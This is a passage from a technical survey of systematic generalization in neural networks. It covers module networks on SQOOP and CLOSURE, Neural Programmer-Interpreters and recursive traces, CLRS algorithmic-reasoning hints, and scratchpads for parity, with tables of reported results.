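The module networks in this study use three modules, one for each word of the question. Bahdanau and colleagues compared three ways of connecting them:

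- In the **tree**, one module looks for A in the image and another looks for B. The third module applies the relation to the two results.
- In the **chain**, the module for A looks at the image and passes its result to the module for B, which passes its own result to the module for the relation.
- The **chain with shortcuts** is the same, except that every module also sees the image.

At *k* = 1, the tree made almost no errors. MAC got 13.7% of the test questions wrong and FiLM 34.7%, while guessing would get 50% wrong. The chain did little better than guessing and still failed badly at *k* = 18. A chain with shortcuts did about as well as the generic networks. Modularity alone therefore explains very little of the tree's success, since the tree and the chain have the same modules and differ only in how those modules are connected.

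The tree probably succeeds because its module for B gets the same input whatever the other object is. In the chain, the module for B gets its input from the module for A. At *k* = 1, a module in the middle of the chain has been trained on the output of only a few other modules, so a new pair of objects gives it unfamiliar input. The chain had enough capacity for the task, since it could learn all the questions when all of them appeared in training.

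MAC's error rate varied widely between runs. It was about 0.5% in 3 of 15 runs, while every FiLM run had an error rate of about 30%. In MAC's successful runs, one step focused on the first object's word and another on the second object's word. MAC can therefore learn to split the work correctly by itself, but it usually doesn't. Increasing the size of each state from 128 numbers to 256 reduced MAC's average error rate to 4.6%.

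### Learning the structure from answers

The designers of the tree knew that the two objects should be handled separately and that the relation should come last. To find out whether a network can learn this from answers, Bahdanau and colleagues let it choose between the tree and the chain. It runs both layouts and weights their answers by a probability that changes during training:

P(yes) = p(tree) · P(yes | tree) + p(chain) · P(yes | chain)

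One type of module tested gives each word its own weights. The other uses the same weights for all words, and each word only adjusts the strength of the features, much as in FiLM.

| Type of module | Probability of the tree at the start | Errors at *k* = 1 | Errors at *k* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weights | 10% | 31.9% | 4.0% |
| Separate weights | 50% | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| Separate weights | 90% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
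| Shared weights | 10% | 47.5% | 5.1% |
| Shared weights | 50% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Shared weights | 90% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

When the tree started at 10%, the networks didn't switch to it at *k* = 1. In a more realistic task, the tree would be unlikely to start even that high, because the number of possible layouts grows exponentially with the number of modules.

These networks never settled on a layout, although the 1.6% error in the second row suggests that they found the right structure. The tree's probability ended at about 56%. By itself, the tree was right about 99% of the time and the chain about 60%. If the tree gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the chain gives a wrong answer a probability of 100%, the right answer still gets 0.56 × 0.99 = 0.55 of the total probability and narrowly wins.

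In another experiment, Bahdanau and colleagues fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to use.

| System | Errors at *k* = 1 | Errors at *k* = 2 | Errors at *k* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with learned choice of words | 27.2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| MAC | 13.7% | 9.2% | 0.5% |

At *k* = 1, a module that should look for A can also use the word "B", because the two words nearly always occur together. Adding a second partner for each object (*k* = 2) corrected this in nine of ten runs. MAC succeeded in only one of ten runs at *k* = 2, so the fixed tree made the remaining structure easier to learn.

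These experiments suggest why it is hard to learn the right structure from answers. Answers can help choose between two structures only if the structures give different answers to some training questions. With little variety in training, a structure that generalizes and one that doesn't may fit equally well. Reasoning shortcuts in rule-based systems have the same cause. More varied training data can rule out the bad structures, but by *k* = 18 even MAC needs little help to generalize. Learned structure was least reliable when training had little variety, which is also when having the right structure mattered most.

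D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix found in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) that a correct layout isn't always sufficient either. They always supplied the correct layout and varied how many operations shared a module. One of their datasets shows handwritten digits in different colors, sizes and lighting conditions, with 450 possible combinations. All the networks scored close to 100% on familiar combinations, but accuracy on new ones could be very low when training covered only a few. The best designs had an intermediate number of modules. Dividing the part that first processes the image, for example into one network for colors and another for digits, helped most. Earlier module networks nearly always used a single image network for everything. This division resembles giving NS-VQA gray images for recognizing shapes, since in both cases people decide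 in advance which properties to keep apart.

### Familiar phrases in new contexts

SQOOP's questions are all short and have the same form. *CLOSURE*, by Bahdanau and colleagues, uses CLEVR's images and vocabulary but puts familiar phrases in new places. CLEVR includes matching phrases, such as "the same size as the brown cube", and positional phrases, such as "left of the brown cube". CLOSURE uses matching phrases in kinds of questions where CLEVR allows only positional ones. For example, CLEVR's questions with "or" use positional phrases, but a CLOSURE question might ask how many objects are either cubes or cylinders that are "the same size as the red object".

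CLOSURE has seven such tests of 3,600 questions each. The last two columns of the table show results for module networks that received the correct program for every test question.

| New context for the matching phrase | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA | Tensor modules | Vector modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "or" | 34.4% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 44.8% | 91.5% |
| After "or", with a positional phrase | 35.2% | 70.4% | 50.4% | 47.9% | 88.6% |
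| After "and", with a positional phrase | 41.4% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 64.9% | 86.3% |
| Inside a positional phrase | 62.0% | 76.8% | 97.3% | 79.3% | 98.7% |
| Around a positional phrase | 93.4% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| In a comparison | 66.2% | 65.3% | 96.1% | 90.7% | 98.5% |
| In a comparison, with a positional phrase | 65.8% | 66.2% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 98.4% |

On the most similar ordinary CLEVR questions, nearly all of these systems scored above 90%. NS-VQA scored 100% on those questions but only 33.3% on the "and" test. Because its operations are hand-written, the failure must come from the network that translates questions into programs. That network had trained on all 700,000 of CLEVR's annotated programs and had learned both kinds of phrase, but it often failed to write the right program when a question asked, for instance, for the color of an object that is left of a red cylinder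 and also matches a red block in size. With a hand-written executor, the program generator still has to generalize systematically, and SCAN had already exposed this weakness in networks that translate one sequence into another.

### What modules pass to each other

The tensor modules, which come from the 2017 module system, had the correct programs, so their failures have a different cause. They scored 94.4% on ordinary "or" questions but 44.8% on the new ones. Each module passes on a block of 14 × 14 × 128 = 25,088 numbers, which Bahdanau and colleagues suspected was too many. A module that outputs so many numbers can include details that are useful only to the modules that usually follow it, and a different module may not be able to handle them.

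Their vector modules pass much less information to each other. Each module processes the image directly, and the results of earlier modules only set the γ and β with which it adjusts the image features, as in FiLM. The module then outputs the largest value of each feature across the image grid, so the next module gets one number per feature instead of 196.

Unlike the old design, this one also shares weights between modules and gives each module access to the image. Bahdanau and colleagues tested versions with these changes but without the narrow connection, and these versions still fell short on the new questions. The narrow connection therefore seems to be an important cause of the improvement. But it can hurt performance on other tasks, since vector modules do very poorly on a version of SHAPES that requires detailed information about positions. Bahdanau and colleagues also left open why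 the old tensor modules generalized almost perfectly on SQOOP when they had a tree layout.

Even the vector modules depend on getting the correct program. When they ran programs from the learned generator instead of the correct ones, their score fell from 91.5% to 64.9% on the first "or" test and from 86.3% to 32.5% on the "and" test.

### A few examples have an all-or-nothing effect

Bahdanau and colleagues then trained the models further on 36 examples of each new kind of question, 252 in total. When these examples came with programs, NS-VQA scored 100% on all seven tests. When they came only with answers, NS-VQA had to find the programs through REINFORCE, and it scored at least 99.5% on six of the tests but only 51.2% on the "and" test. The vector modules showed the same pattern, with 40.8% on the "and" test.

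The search never sampled the right program for an "and" question because that program was so improbable. It found the right programs on the other six tests. A few successes were enough because a single program pattern covers every question of its kind.

MAC improved more evenly because it can learn from each example without first finding a program. Its accuracy rose from 63.7% to 93.0% on the "and" test, where the program-based systems had failed. But it reached only 80.7% and 83.3% on the two comparison tests, versus about 99% on similar CLEVR questions.

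Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, avoided the search for programs and reached 96.1% on CLOSURE with answers alone. Their system works out what every phrase in a question refers to, from single words up to the whole question. It builds each phrase from two shorter, adjacent ones. "Left of the red sphere", for instance, could divide into "left" and "of the red sphere" or into "left of" and "the red sphere". The system considers every division and averages the results according to learned weights α:

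meaning of phrase = Σ α(k) · meaning when divided at word k, summed over all k

As in Neural Programmer, averaging lets ordinary gradient descent adjust the weights. The system also computes the probability that a phrase refers to each object in the image. It can combine the objects of two shorter phrases in four ways: keep one phrase's objects, take the overlap, take the union, or apply a general network that uses the image. It can never use words outside the phrase, which keeps it from memorizing whole questions.

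This result shows that a system can learn its layouts from answers. But people still designed the four operations, supplied features for each object, and built in the assumption that the meaning of a phrase depends on two adjacent parts. That assumption suits CLOSURE very well. On a test with arithmetic expressions, the same approach scored 98.4% on new combinations, while a Transformer scored 2.9%.

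### Do modules do their intended jobs?

A readable program explains how a module network reaches its answers only if each module does what its label suggests. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested this on NLVR2, where a system judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs. For "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs, and compares the two numbers. In one example, the *find dogs* module missed a dog that wasn't black because it had merged finding dogs with filtering for black, but the final answer was still right.

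To measure how common this is, experts marked the correct output of each module for 536 examples. The networks always had the correct program, so any wrong output came from the module. The table gives accuracy on the sentences and an F1 score for the modules' outputs. The highest possible F1 score was 0.89, because the system's object detector didn't find every object.

| Version of the module network | Accuracy | F1 for module outputs |
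|---|---|---|
| Flexible *count* module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| *Count* only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* also allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with words read out of context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with *find* and *filter* trained beforehand | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Both of these changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The most accurate version had the least faithful modules. Its *count* module had access to the image, so it could do the work of *find* and *filter* by itself, and those modules got little useful feedback. A simpler *count* that receives only their outputs gives the right number only if those outputs are roughly right. Word representations also made the modules less faithful. Language networks adjust each word's representation to its context, so in "red car" the representation of "car" may already include redness. *Find* then selects only red cars,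 which leaves nothing for *filter* to do. Removing the context reduced this problem. *Find* and *filter* were also pretrained on labeled objects from another dataset, so part of the improvement came from extra supervision.

Evidence is mixed on whether more faithful modules work better in new combinations. Subramanian and colleagues ran three such tests on NLVR2, including one with longer programs than in training. The faithful versions did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On DROP, a dataset of questions about written passages, they trained a system on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Extra labels for some module outputs raised its F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. These labels also made the modules more faithful, but they may have helped in other ways, so the experiment doesn't show that faithfulness caused the improvement.

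### Making programs easy to pass on

Vani, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, tried to get systematic programs from very few annotations. Their method borrows from research on how languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples. Regular patterns are easier to pick up from these than arbitrary ones, so over many generations the language becomes more regular. Vani and colleagues treated programs as the language in which the program generator communicates with the modules. Training repeats three phases:

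1. **Interacting.** The generator and the modules train together on answers, and the generator also trains on the few annotated programs.
2. **Transmitting.** The generator writes programs for a sample of training questions. Annotated programs replace its own where they exist.
3. **Learning.** A new generator trains on these programs, but only briefly, so that it picks up the regular patterns and not the oddities. New modules then train on the programs it writes.

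The SHAPES questions follow 12 templates. Vani and colleagues used seven for training and the other five to test new combinations. They used modules that combine the 2017 tensors with FiLM's adjustments.

| Annotated programs | New templates, ordinary training | New templates, iterated learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60.5% | 85.8% |
| 135 | 69.2% | 97.1% |

All these versions answered every training question correctly, so the difference is entirely in how well they generalized. How much the method helps also depends on the modules. With the original tensor modules, it improved accuracy on new templates by only two or three percentage points.

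On CLEVR, Vani and colleagues used 100 annotated programs, and their tensor modules scored 96.4% with iterated learning and 91.2% without it. The 2017 system needed 18,000 programs to reach 95.4%. Much of this reduction probably came from using the annotated programs throughout joint training, whereas the 2017 system used them only at the start. Iterated learning isn't the main reason, because the vector modules reached 96.0% without it.

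Iterated learning made a bigger difference on CLOSURE. With vector modules, it raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.3% on the first "or" test and from 66.0% to 87.3% on the first comparison test. But results varied widely between runs, and average accuracy on the "and" test fell from 40.0% to 33.5%. Training new modules for every generation would have taken too long on CLEVR, so Vani and colleagues kept the old ones. They reported that learning the programs for module networks without any annotations was still infeasible.

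### When modules specialize

In all these experiments, the designers hoped that each module would specialize in one job. In *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically when this happens in linear networks, a simplified case where the outputs are weighted sums of the inputs. They studied this case because exact formulas describe how such networks learn.

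The smallest example has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colors. The network receives each object's size, shape and color as input, along with a separate signal identifying the object. Some outputs depend only on the shared properties, while others are unique to one object. The network can produce the first kind of output either by using the relevant property or by memorizing the right output for each of the eight objects.

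Using only the shared properties requires far fewer examples than memorizing, which requires all eight. Three examples are enough if none is redundant, and four random ones are enough 91% of the time. Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as learning the simpler part of a task separately from the rest, so that this smaller number of examples is enough.

They prove that an ordinary network without modules never fully achieves this separation on any dataset of this kind. Each red object's identity signal also predicts red, so gradient descent uses both the color input and the identity signals. If each of the eight objects has one identity signal of the same strength as the properties, the trained network gets eight-ninths of its output for color from the color input and one-ninth from the identity signals. The definition is strict enough that a network can fail it and still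 give the right yes-or-no answer for most new objects, because a contribution of one-ninth will rarely change the answer.

Dividing the network by its outputs helps, but the part that produces the shared outputs still uses the identity signals. To be fully systematic, a network must also divide its inputs so that one module receives only the shared properties. Any object-specific information that reaches this module breaks the separation. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module for red that is shown many pictures of Ferraris. It may learn to recognize typical features of cars, which won't help it find a red ball.

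In another experiment, a nonlinear image network had to identify each digit in a row of three handwritten digits and also choose the whole number from a list of 1,000. When the two tasks shared all their layers, learning the whole numbers interfered with learning the digits, and the digit predictions generalized less well. With separate layers, the error for individual digits was close to zero on both training and test images.

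The theory explains why modules so often fail to specialize, but it doesn't show how to find the right division. In practice, people often choose the division themselves. In *Improving Systematic Generalization Through Modularity and Augmentation*, Ruis and Lake (2022) studied gSCAN, a task in which an agent follows written commands in a grid of objects. They divided the task into parts such as perception and navigation and generated additional training examples. The combination improved exact-match accuracy by 70% and 40% on two tests where earlier systems had made no progress, but they concluded that systematic generalization was still very difficult even in this artificial world.

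A network can also divide into modules during training. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a penalty that encourages this. In one test, networks had to learn functions composed of several randomly chosen sine waves. The modular networks did about as well as the others on familiar input ranges and much better on unfamiliar ones, and their modules had learned the correct component functions apart from differences in scale. The parts of these functions were cleanly separable, so the division was much easier to find than it would be in photographs or natural language.

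## What do worked intermediate steps add?

People can also train a network on execution traces. The trace for 27 + 58, for example, is "add 7 and 8, write 5, carry 1, add 2, 5 and 1, write 8." A network trained on this trace gets a label for every step, while one trained only on the answer, 85, has to learn to use columns and carrying without those labels. The same few steps, repeated, also work for numbers with thousands of digits.

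### A network that calls programs

*Neural Programmer-Interpreters* (Reed and de Freitas, 2015) presented a network, NPI, that learns from such traces. For addition, it works on a scratch pad with four rows: one for each number, one for the carries and one for the answer. Each row has a pointer, and the network receives only the four digits at the pointers.

NPI stores a vector for each program in a program memory, and a single recurrent network, the core, runs all the programs. At each step, the core receives the current program's vector, the program's arguments, and the digits at the pointers. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that program, and the probability that the current program has finished. The arguments bind values to roles, so the program that writes a digit works with any digit and any row.

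When the core calls a program, the system saves the core's internal state on a stack, and the called program starts with a blank state. When the probability of having finished exceeds 0.5, the system returns to the calling program and restores its state. For 27 + 58, the main calls are:

| Program | Called by | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| *add1* | *add* | adds 7 and 8, writes 5 |
| *carry* | *add1* | writes 1 in the carry row, one column to the left |
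| *lshift* | *add* | moves all four pointers one column to the left |
| *add1* | *add* | adds 2, 5 and 1, writes 8 |
| *lshift* | *add* | moves the pointers left again, where no digits remain |

Training on full traces needs no search for programs. At each step, it makes the correct program, the correct arguments and the correct decision about stopping more probable:

log P(step) = log P(program) + log P(arguments) + log P(stop or continue)

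Reed and de Freitas tested NPI on bubble sort, which repeatedly sweeps through a list and swaps neighbors that are in the wrong order. They trained it on 64 traces for each length from 2 to 20, or 1,216 in total. NPI learned to sort lists of up to about 60 numbers. On longer lists, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps. An ordinary recurrent network trained on the same number of examples failed on lists longer than 25.

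When all lists had 20 numbers, NPI sorted almost perfectly after 8 traces, while the ordinary network needed more than 250 examples. Comparing these counts somewhat exaggerates NPI's advantage, since a single trace for a list this long contains hundreds of labeled steps.

On addition problems, NPI trained on 32 examples for lengths of 1 to 20 digits and made no errors at any length tested, up to 3,000 digits. But an ordinary recurrent network trained without traces, on twice as many examples, still worked up to just over 2,000 digits when Reed and de Freitas lined up the columns and fed them in from right to left. For addition, much of the benefit therefore seems to come from handling one column at a time, which can also be done through the input format.

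### Traces that make a proof possible

Testing a network on 3,000 digits doesn't show what it will do with 3,001. *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* (Cai, Shin and Song, 2017) solved this problem by changing the traces and leaving the network's design almost unchanged. In the original traces, *add* loops over the columns, and the core's internal state carries over from each column to the next. In the new ones, *add* handles one column and then calls itself to handle the rest. Each call starts with a blank state, so the core has no record of how many columns came before. All it needs from them is the carry, which is on the scratch pad.

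This limits what has to be checked. Each call to *add* runs for a fixed number of steps and involves at most two neighboring columns, so there are only finitely many situations it can meet. Let V be the set of these situations, M the network and P the correct program. The network is correct for numbers of any length if:

M(i) = P(i) for every i in V

Cai and colleagues constructed 20,181 addition problems that cover all of V and found that the network took the correct steps in every one. A longer sum only repeats situations from this set, so the network must get it right too. Their proof assumes that the two numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, though they note that slightly larger sets would remove these limits. The looping version cannot be checked this way, because after 500 columns its internal state may be one that never occurs in a shorter problem.

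| Task | Training traces | Looping version | Recursive version | Problems needed for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, up to 3 digits | 100% up to 5,000 digits | 100% up to 5,000 digits | 20,181 |
| Topological sort | 6, graphs of 5 or 7 nodes | 100% up to 120 nodes | 100% up to 120 nodes | 73 |
| Quicksort | 4, lists of 5 | 73% at length 11, 0% at 70 | 100% up to 70 | 1 |
| Bubble sort | 100, lists of 2 | 7% at length 3, 0% at 8 | 100% up to 90 | 1, for a variant |

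Topological sort orders the nodes of a graph so that every arrow points from an earlier node to a later one. For this task and for addition, recursion added a guarantee but didn't improve accuracy, because the looping versions already made no errors. Recursion did improve accuracy with even fewer training traces. After training on only five one-digit sums, the recursive network could add long numbers made of those sums, while the looping network could not. For example, training on 8 + 2 and 2 + 3 let the recursive network add 822 + 233.

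The traces have to be designed carefully. Bubble sort needed three recursive calls, and a version with only one scored 23% on lists of three numbers and 0% on lists of eight. To make the proof for bubble sort manageable, Cai and colleagues changed the network's input to the result of each comparison instead of the numbers. The method depends on a small set of possible inputs, so it wouldn't work if the digits were handwritten images.

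### Replacing full traces

A full trace contains the elementary operations, such as moving a pointer, and the programs that called them. In *Neural Program Lattices*, Li, Tarlow and colleagues (2017) trained a version of NPI mostly on plain lists of operations, because operations like a computer user's clicks are easy to record, whereas someone has to annotate the programs behind them.

Many arrangements of calls can produce the same list, and the system is trained to maximize their total probability, much as DeepProbLog does with pairs of digits. The number of arrangements grows exponentially with length, so the system merges those that have performed the same number of operations and are at the same call depth, averaging their internal states.

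Li, Tarlow and colleagues trained their system on addition with 16 examples for each length from 1 to 10 digits, only one of which was a full trace. On tests of up to 1,000 digits, it did about as well as NPI trained with 16 full traces for each length. NPI trained on the ten full traces alone did not generalize beyond 10 digits. The method reduced the number of full traces from 160 to 10, but the other 150 examples still listed every elementary operation in the right order.

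In *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019) trained a system, AlphaNPI, without giving it any traces. They gave it a list of programs to learn, a level for each program that limits which others it can call, and a test of whether each program has succeeded. For bubble sort, the test is whether the list is in order. The system searches for a sequence of calls that passes the test, using the same kind of tree search that AlphaZero used to play Go, and then trains its network on the sequences it finds. It learns the simplest programs first.

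The table shows accuracy on long lists. The looping version trained on lists of at most 7 numbers, and the recursive version on lists of at most 4.

| Length of list | Looping, with search | Looping, network alone | Recursive, with search | Recursive, network alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 70% |
| 60 | 95% | 40% | 100% | 35% |
| 100 | 40% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

At sorting, the recursive system matches NPI trained on recursive traces only if it also searches during the test, so the network by itself had not learned to sort reliably. The network did better on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. After training with 2 disks, it solved every 12-disk test without search, though each takes at least 4,095 moves.

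The tests for the smaller programs also help with intermediate steps, because the system earns a reward for completing part of the task. When Pierrot and colleagues removed the smaller programs and trained on lists of up to four numbers, accuracy was 94% on lists of three, 42% on lists of four and 1% on lists of six.

### Hints for textbook algorithms

Research on training networks to follow known algorithms is now called neural algorithmic reasoning. Its standard benchmark, from *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022), covers 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including methods for sorting, searching and finding shortest paths.

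CLRS represents every problem as a graph. In sorting, for example, each number in the list becomes a node. A graph neural network then repeatedly updates every node using messages from the nodes connected to it. The benchmark also supplies hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states. *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning* (2023) gives the example of quicksort, whose hints include its left and right pointers. For bubble sort, the hints are the current order of the list and the two positions to compare next.

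The network predicts the hints at every step, and its predictions become part of its input for the next one. With teacher forcing, training replaces these predictions with the correct hints, so that one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the example. Training reduces the sum of two kinds of error:

total error = error in the answer + Σ error in the hints, summed over all steps

Hints often fail to help a network learn an algorithm's steps and apply them to larger problems. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) compared several methods on 18 algorithms, training on at most 16 nodes and testing on 64. Even the standard network had a higher average score without hints than with them on 12 of the algorithms, although some differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

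The researchers' improved network, trained without hints, beat the standard network trained with hints on 14 of the 18 tasks. They kept the part of the network that produces intermediate predictions and reads them back in, but didn't train these predictions to match anything. They also removed information about each number's position in the list when the answer doesn't depend on it.

For sorting and a few other tasks, they added a second training signal. Any method that sorts by comparing numbers treats the lists (3, 1, 2) and (30, 10, 20) the same way, because only the relative order matters. The second signal pushes the network toward similar internal states for such pairs. It doesn't require a trace, but people still have to know which inputs are equivalent.

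| Algorithm | Hints, standard | Hints, Hint-ReLIC | No hints, standard | No hints, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 75.3 | 92.7 | 77.3 | 98.7 |
| Heapsort | 32.1 | 95.2 | 68.5 | 98.7 |
| Dijkstra (shortest paths from one node) | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 97.0 |
| Strongly connected components | 38.5 | 76.8 | 57.6 | 66.4 |
| Floyd–Warshall (shortest paths between all nodes) | 46.5 | 72.2 | 40.8 | 42.2 |

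Hint-ReLIC, a 2023 method by Bevilacqua and colleagues, makes better use of hints by training the network to ignore parts of the input that don't affect the current step. It still has the best results on most of the graph algorithms. The benefit of hints therefore depends on the algorithm and on how training uses them.

*FloydNet* (2026) also reports mixed results. Hints improved its scores on six algorithms, including depth-first search, but not on most of the others. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. Predicting hints takes extra memory, so the networks that did so had only 8 layers, while the others had 32 to 80.

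### When a network ignores or outgrows its hints

One reason hints may not help is that they impose an order that doesn't suit the network. Insertion sort moves one number at a time into its place, whereas a graph neural network updates all the numbers at once. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova found that a network trained without hints settled on almost all of its final answer in the first few steps.

A network trained with hints may do much the same. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the official CLRS network on insertion sort with lists of 16 numbers. During 1,000 training steps, the error in the answers fell quickly, but the error in the hints hardly changed. They then used the part of the network that produces the final answer to read its internal state early. After four processing steps, the state already gave a correctly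 sorted list in 32 of 64 cases, while insertion sort needed at least 14 steps in every case. This is good evidence that the network wasn't using insertion sort, though it doesn't reveal which method it used.

A network can learn to predict every hint in its training data and still fail on larger inputs. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studies breadth-first search, which reaches a starting node's neighbors first, then their neighbors, and so on. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. In 6 of 23 training runs, the network reproduced every hint on all 6,000 training graphs but failed on larger graphs that were both deep and dense. It took several correct steps, then suddenly marked nodes as reached too early.

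Nearly all the training graphs (99%) were at most five steps deep, so the hints didn't show how the internal state should behave after that. The network also received each node's number of neighbors, which breadth-first search doesn't need. When this number was unusually high, the internal state drifted until the network marked every node as reached. Removing this input, fixing it at a typical value, or adding 200 dense graphs to the training data eliminated all the failures. Resetting the internal state every four steps repaired five of the six networks, and recursive traces protect NPI in a similar way.

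### Restricting what the network can carry forward

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, built this protection into the network. After every step, each node's state must be one of a small fixed set, such as "reached" and "not reached", so the network has nowhere to keep other information. Each node also takes a message from exactly one neighbor. Numbers such as distances are stored separately from these states. The network can use them to choose between neighbors and can move them, add them or increase them by one, but it never has to learn arithmetic.

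After training with hints on graphs of at most 16 nodes, this network made no errors on graphs of 1,600 nodes for any of six algorithms, including depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. On breadth-first search, a standard network got 98.5% of the nodes right at this size but didn't get any graph completely right. Without its fixed set of states, this network did no better than the standard networks.

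Because the set of states and messages is finite, people can also check every possible transition, as Cai and colleagues did for recursive programs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova checked their trained networks this way, which let them guarantee correct results on graphs of any size.

The hints were essential here. When they trained the discrete network on breadth-first search without hints, it never reached a perfect score. A network with *k* states tended to use them to number the layers around the starting node, which works only up to distance *k*. In their 2023 results, by contrast, flexible networks did well without hints. Restricting a network's states makes reliable generalization possible but seems to make the right solution harder to find from answers alone.

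Mylonas and Spyropoulos's experiment shows how much help such a design can require. They gave each number in the list one of six states, such as "being inserted", and allowed only neighbors to exchange values. They also supplied the result of every comparison and trained the network on the correct states and values at each step. When they added a label for whether the number being inserted still had to move, the network trained on lists of 16 and sorted every list of 128 correctly. Without that label, it couldn't sort even lists of 16. The network had all the information it needed to compute the label, but it didn't learn to do so.

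### Steps written out as text

Language models can write their intermediate steps in the same form as their answers. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained Transformers to write the results of intermediate computations into a "scratchpad" before giving the final answer. This greatly improved their performance on tasks ranging from adding long numbers to predicting the output of computer programs.

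A Transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each symbol it writes, so writing more symbols lets it do more computation on the problem. The written steps also serve as memory. When adding 27 and 58, the model can write down the carried 1 and read it again when it adds 2 and 5.

However, the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the text grows with the length of the computation and can become hard to use reliably. A language model has to find the current digits in everything it has written, whereas NPI always receives them from its pointers. The survey adds that nothing in a scratchpad checks whether each step follows from the one before. If a model omits the carry in 27 + 58, it adds 2 and 5 correctly but arrives at 75 instead of 85.

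### Why steps can make a task learnable

Parity is the standard example of a task that is easy to learn with intermediate steps and very hard without them. Suppose an input has 30 bits, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of a particular 16 of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. The learner doesn't know which 16 bits matter, and there are 145,422,675 ways to choose them.

Gradient descent needs some sign that a guess is getting closer, and parity provides almost none. A network that has found 15 of the 16 bits is still right on only half of all inputs, because the missing bit reverses the answer half of the time. The difficulty comes from learning by small improvements, not from a lack of information in the examples. A short program that solves linear equations could find the 16 bits from a few dozen random examples.

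A running parity adds one hidden bit at a time. If the first four hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1. If training supplies these values, the learner can find the first bit by comparing the first value with each of the 30 inputs. The second value depends on the first and on one of the 29 remaining inputs, and so on. The learner therefore has to check at most 30 + 29 + … + 15 = 360 possibilities, instead of more than 145 million.

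*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022), by Wies and colleagues, turns this idea into a theorem about neural networks. Each step combines only two bits, *a* and *b*, whose parity is a + b − 2ab. Under the theorem, a simple network trained on the intermediate values can reach any error rate ε above zero, and the number of training updates it needs grows only polynomially with the number of bits and with 1/ε. The guarantee doesn't cover training without the intermediate values.

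Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved three related results for a Transformer with one layer.

| What training supplies | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers only | any gradient-based method with finite numerical precision needs a large number of updates |
| Intermediate parities, with the correct earlier steps as input | one update is enough |
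| The model must continue from its own earlier steps | learning is efficient if extra data let it check whether the steps are sound |

The second result relies on teacher forcing, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes during training. The third suggests that checking the intermediate steps can partly make up for the loss of teacher forcing. An ordinary scratchpad has no such check. The theorems are about whether gradient descent can learn a parity at all, and they don't imply that the trained network will handle longer inputs, which is the main test for NPI and CLRS.

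### The cost of supplying the steps

Writing out the running parities requires knowing the 16 hidden bits, and therefore the solution. All these methods require someone to know the solution in advance, except AlphaNPI, which needs only a way to divide the task into parts and a test for each part. Once someone has written the algorithm as a program, software can easily generate any number of traces. But no such program exists for most tasks people want networks to do, so some researchers use rewards to train language models to find useful steps on their own.

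Traces reduce the number of examples a network needs. Li, Tarlow and colleagues report that a network called the Neural GPU learned from answers alone to add binary numbers 100 times longer than those in training, but it needed tens of thousands of examples and an extensive search for good settings. Their own system needed 160 examples for a similar increase in length with decimal numbers.

Designing the steps also takes work. In CLRS, the network should be able to predict each hint from the previous one in a single round of messages, so hints that suit one type of network may not suit another. Cai and colleagues found that small changes in how they formulated their quicksort traces greatly affected how hard the result was to verify.

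A model trained on an algorithm's intermediate steps is also tied to that algorithm, even if another would suit its architecture better. A network that learns bubble sort perfectly still needs far more steps to sort a long list than one that learns a faster method. Ordinary software already runs either algorithm without errors. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova think the practical value lies in combining algorithms with messy data, for example in a route planner that must estimate changing traffic conditions and find the shortest path. In their 2024 paper, they cite several such systems but note that no established benchmark existed for comparing them.

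## Can language models do without annotated programs and steps?

Pretrained language models have an advantage over networks that have to imitate traces or search for programs from scratch. They have learned to predict huge amounts of text and code, so they often write a plausible program or solution on the first attempt. Since late 2022, researchers have used this ability to answer questions with programs that nobody annotated. More recently, they have trained models to write long solutions by checking only the final answer.

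### Programs written from a prompt

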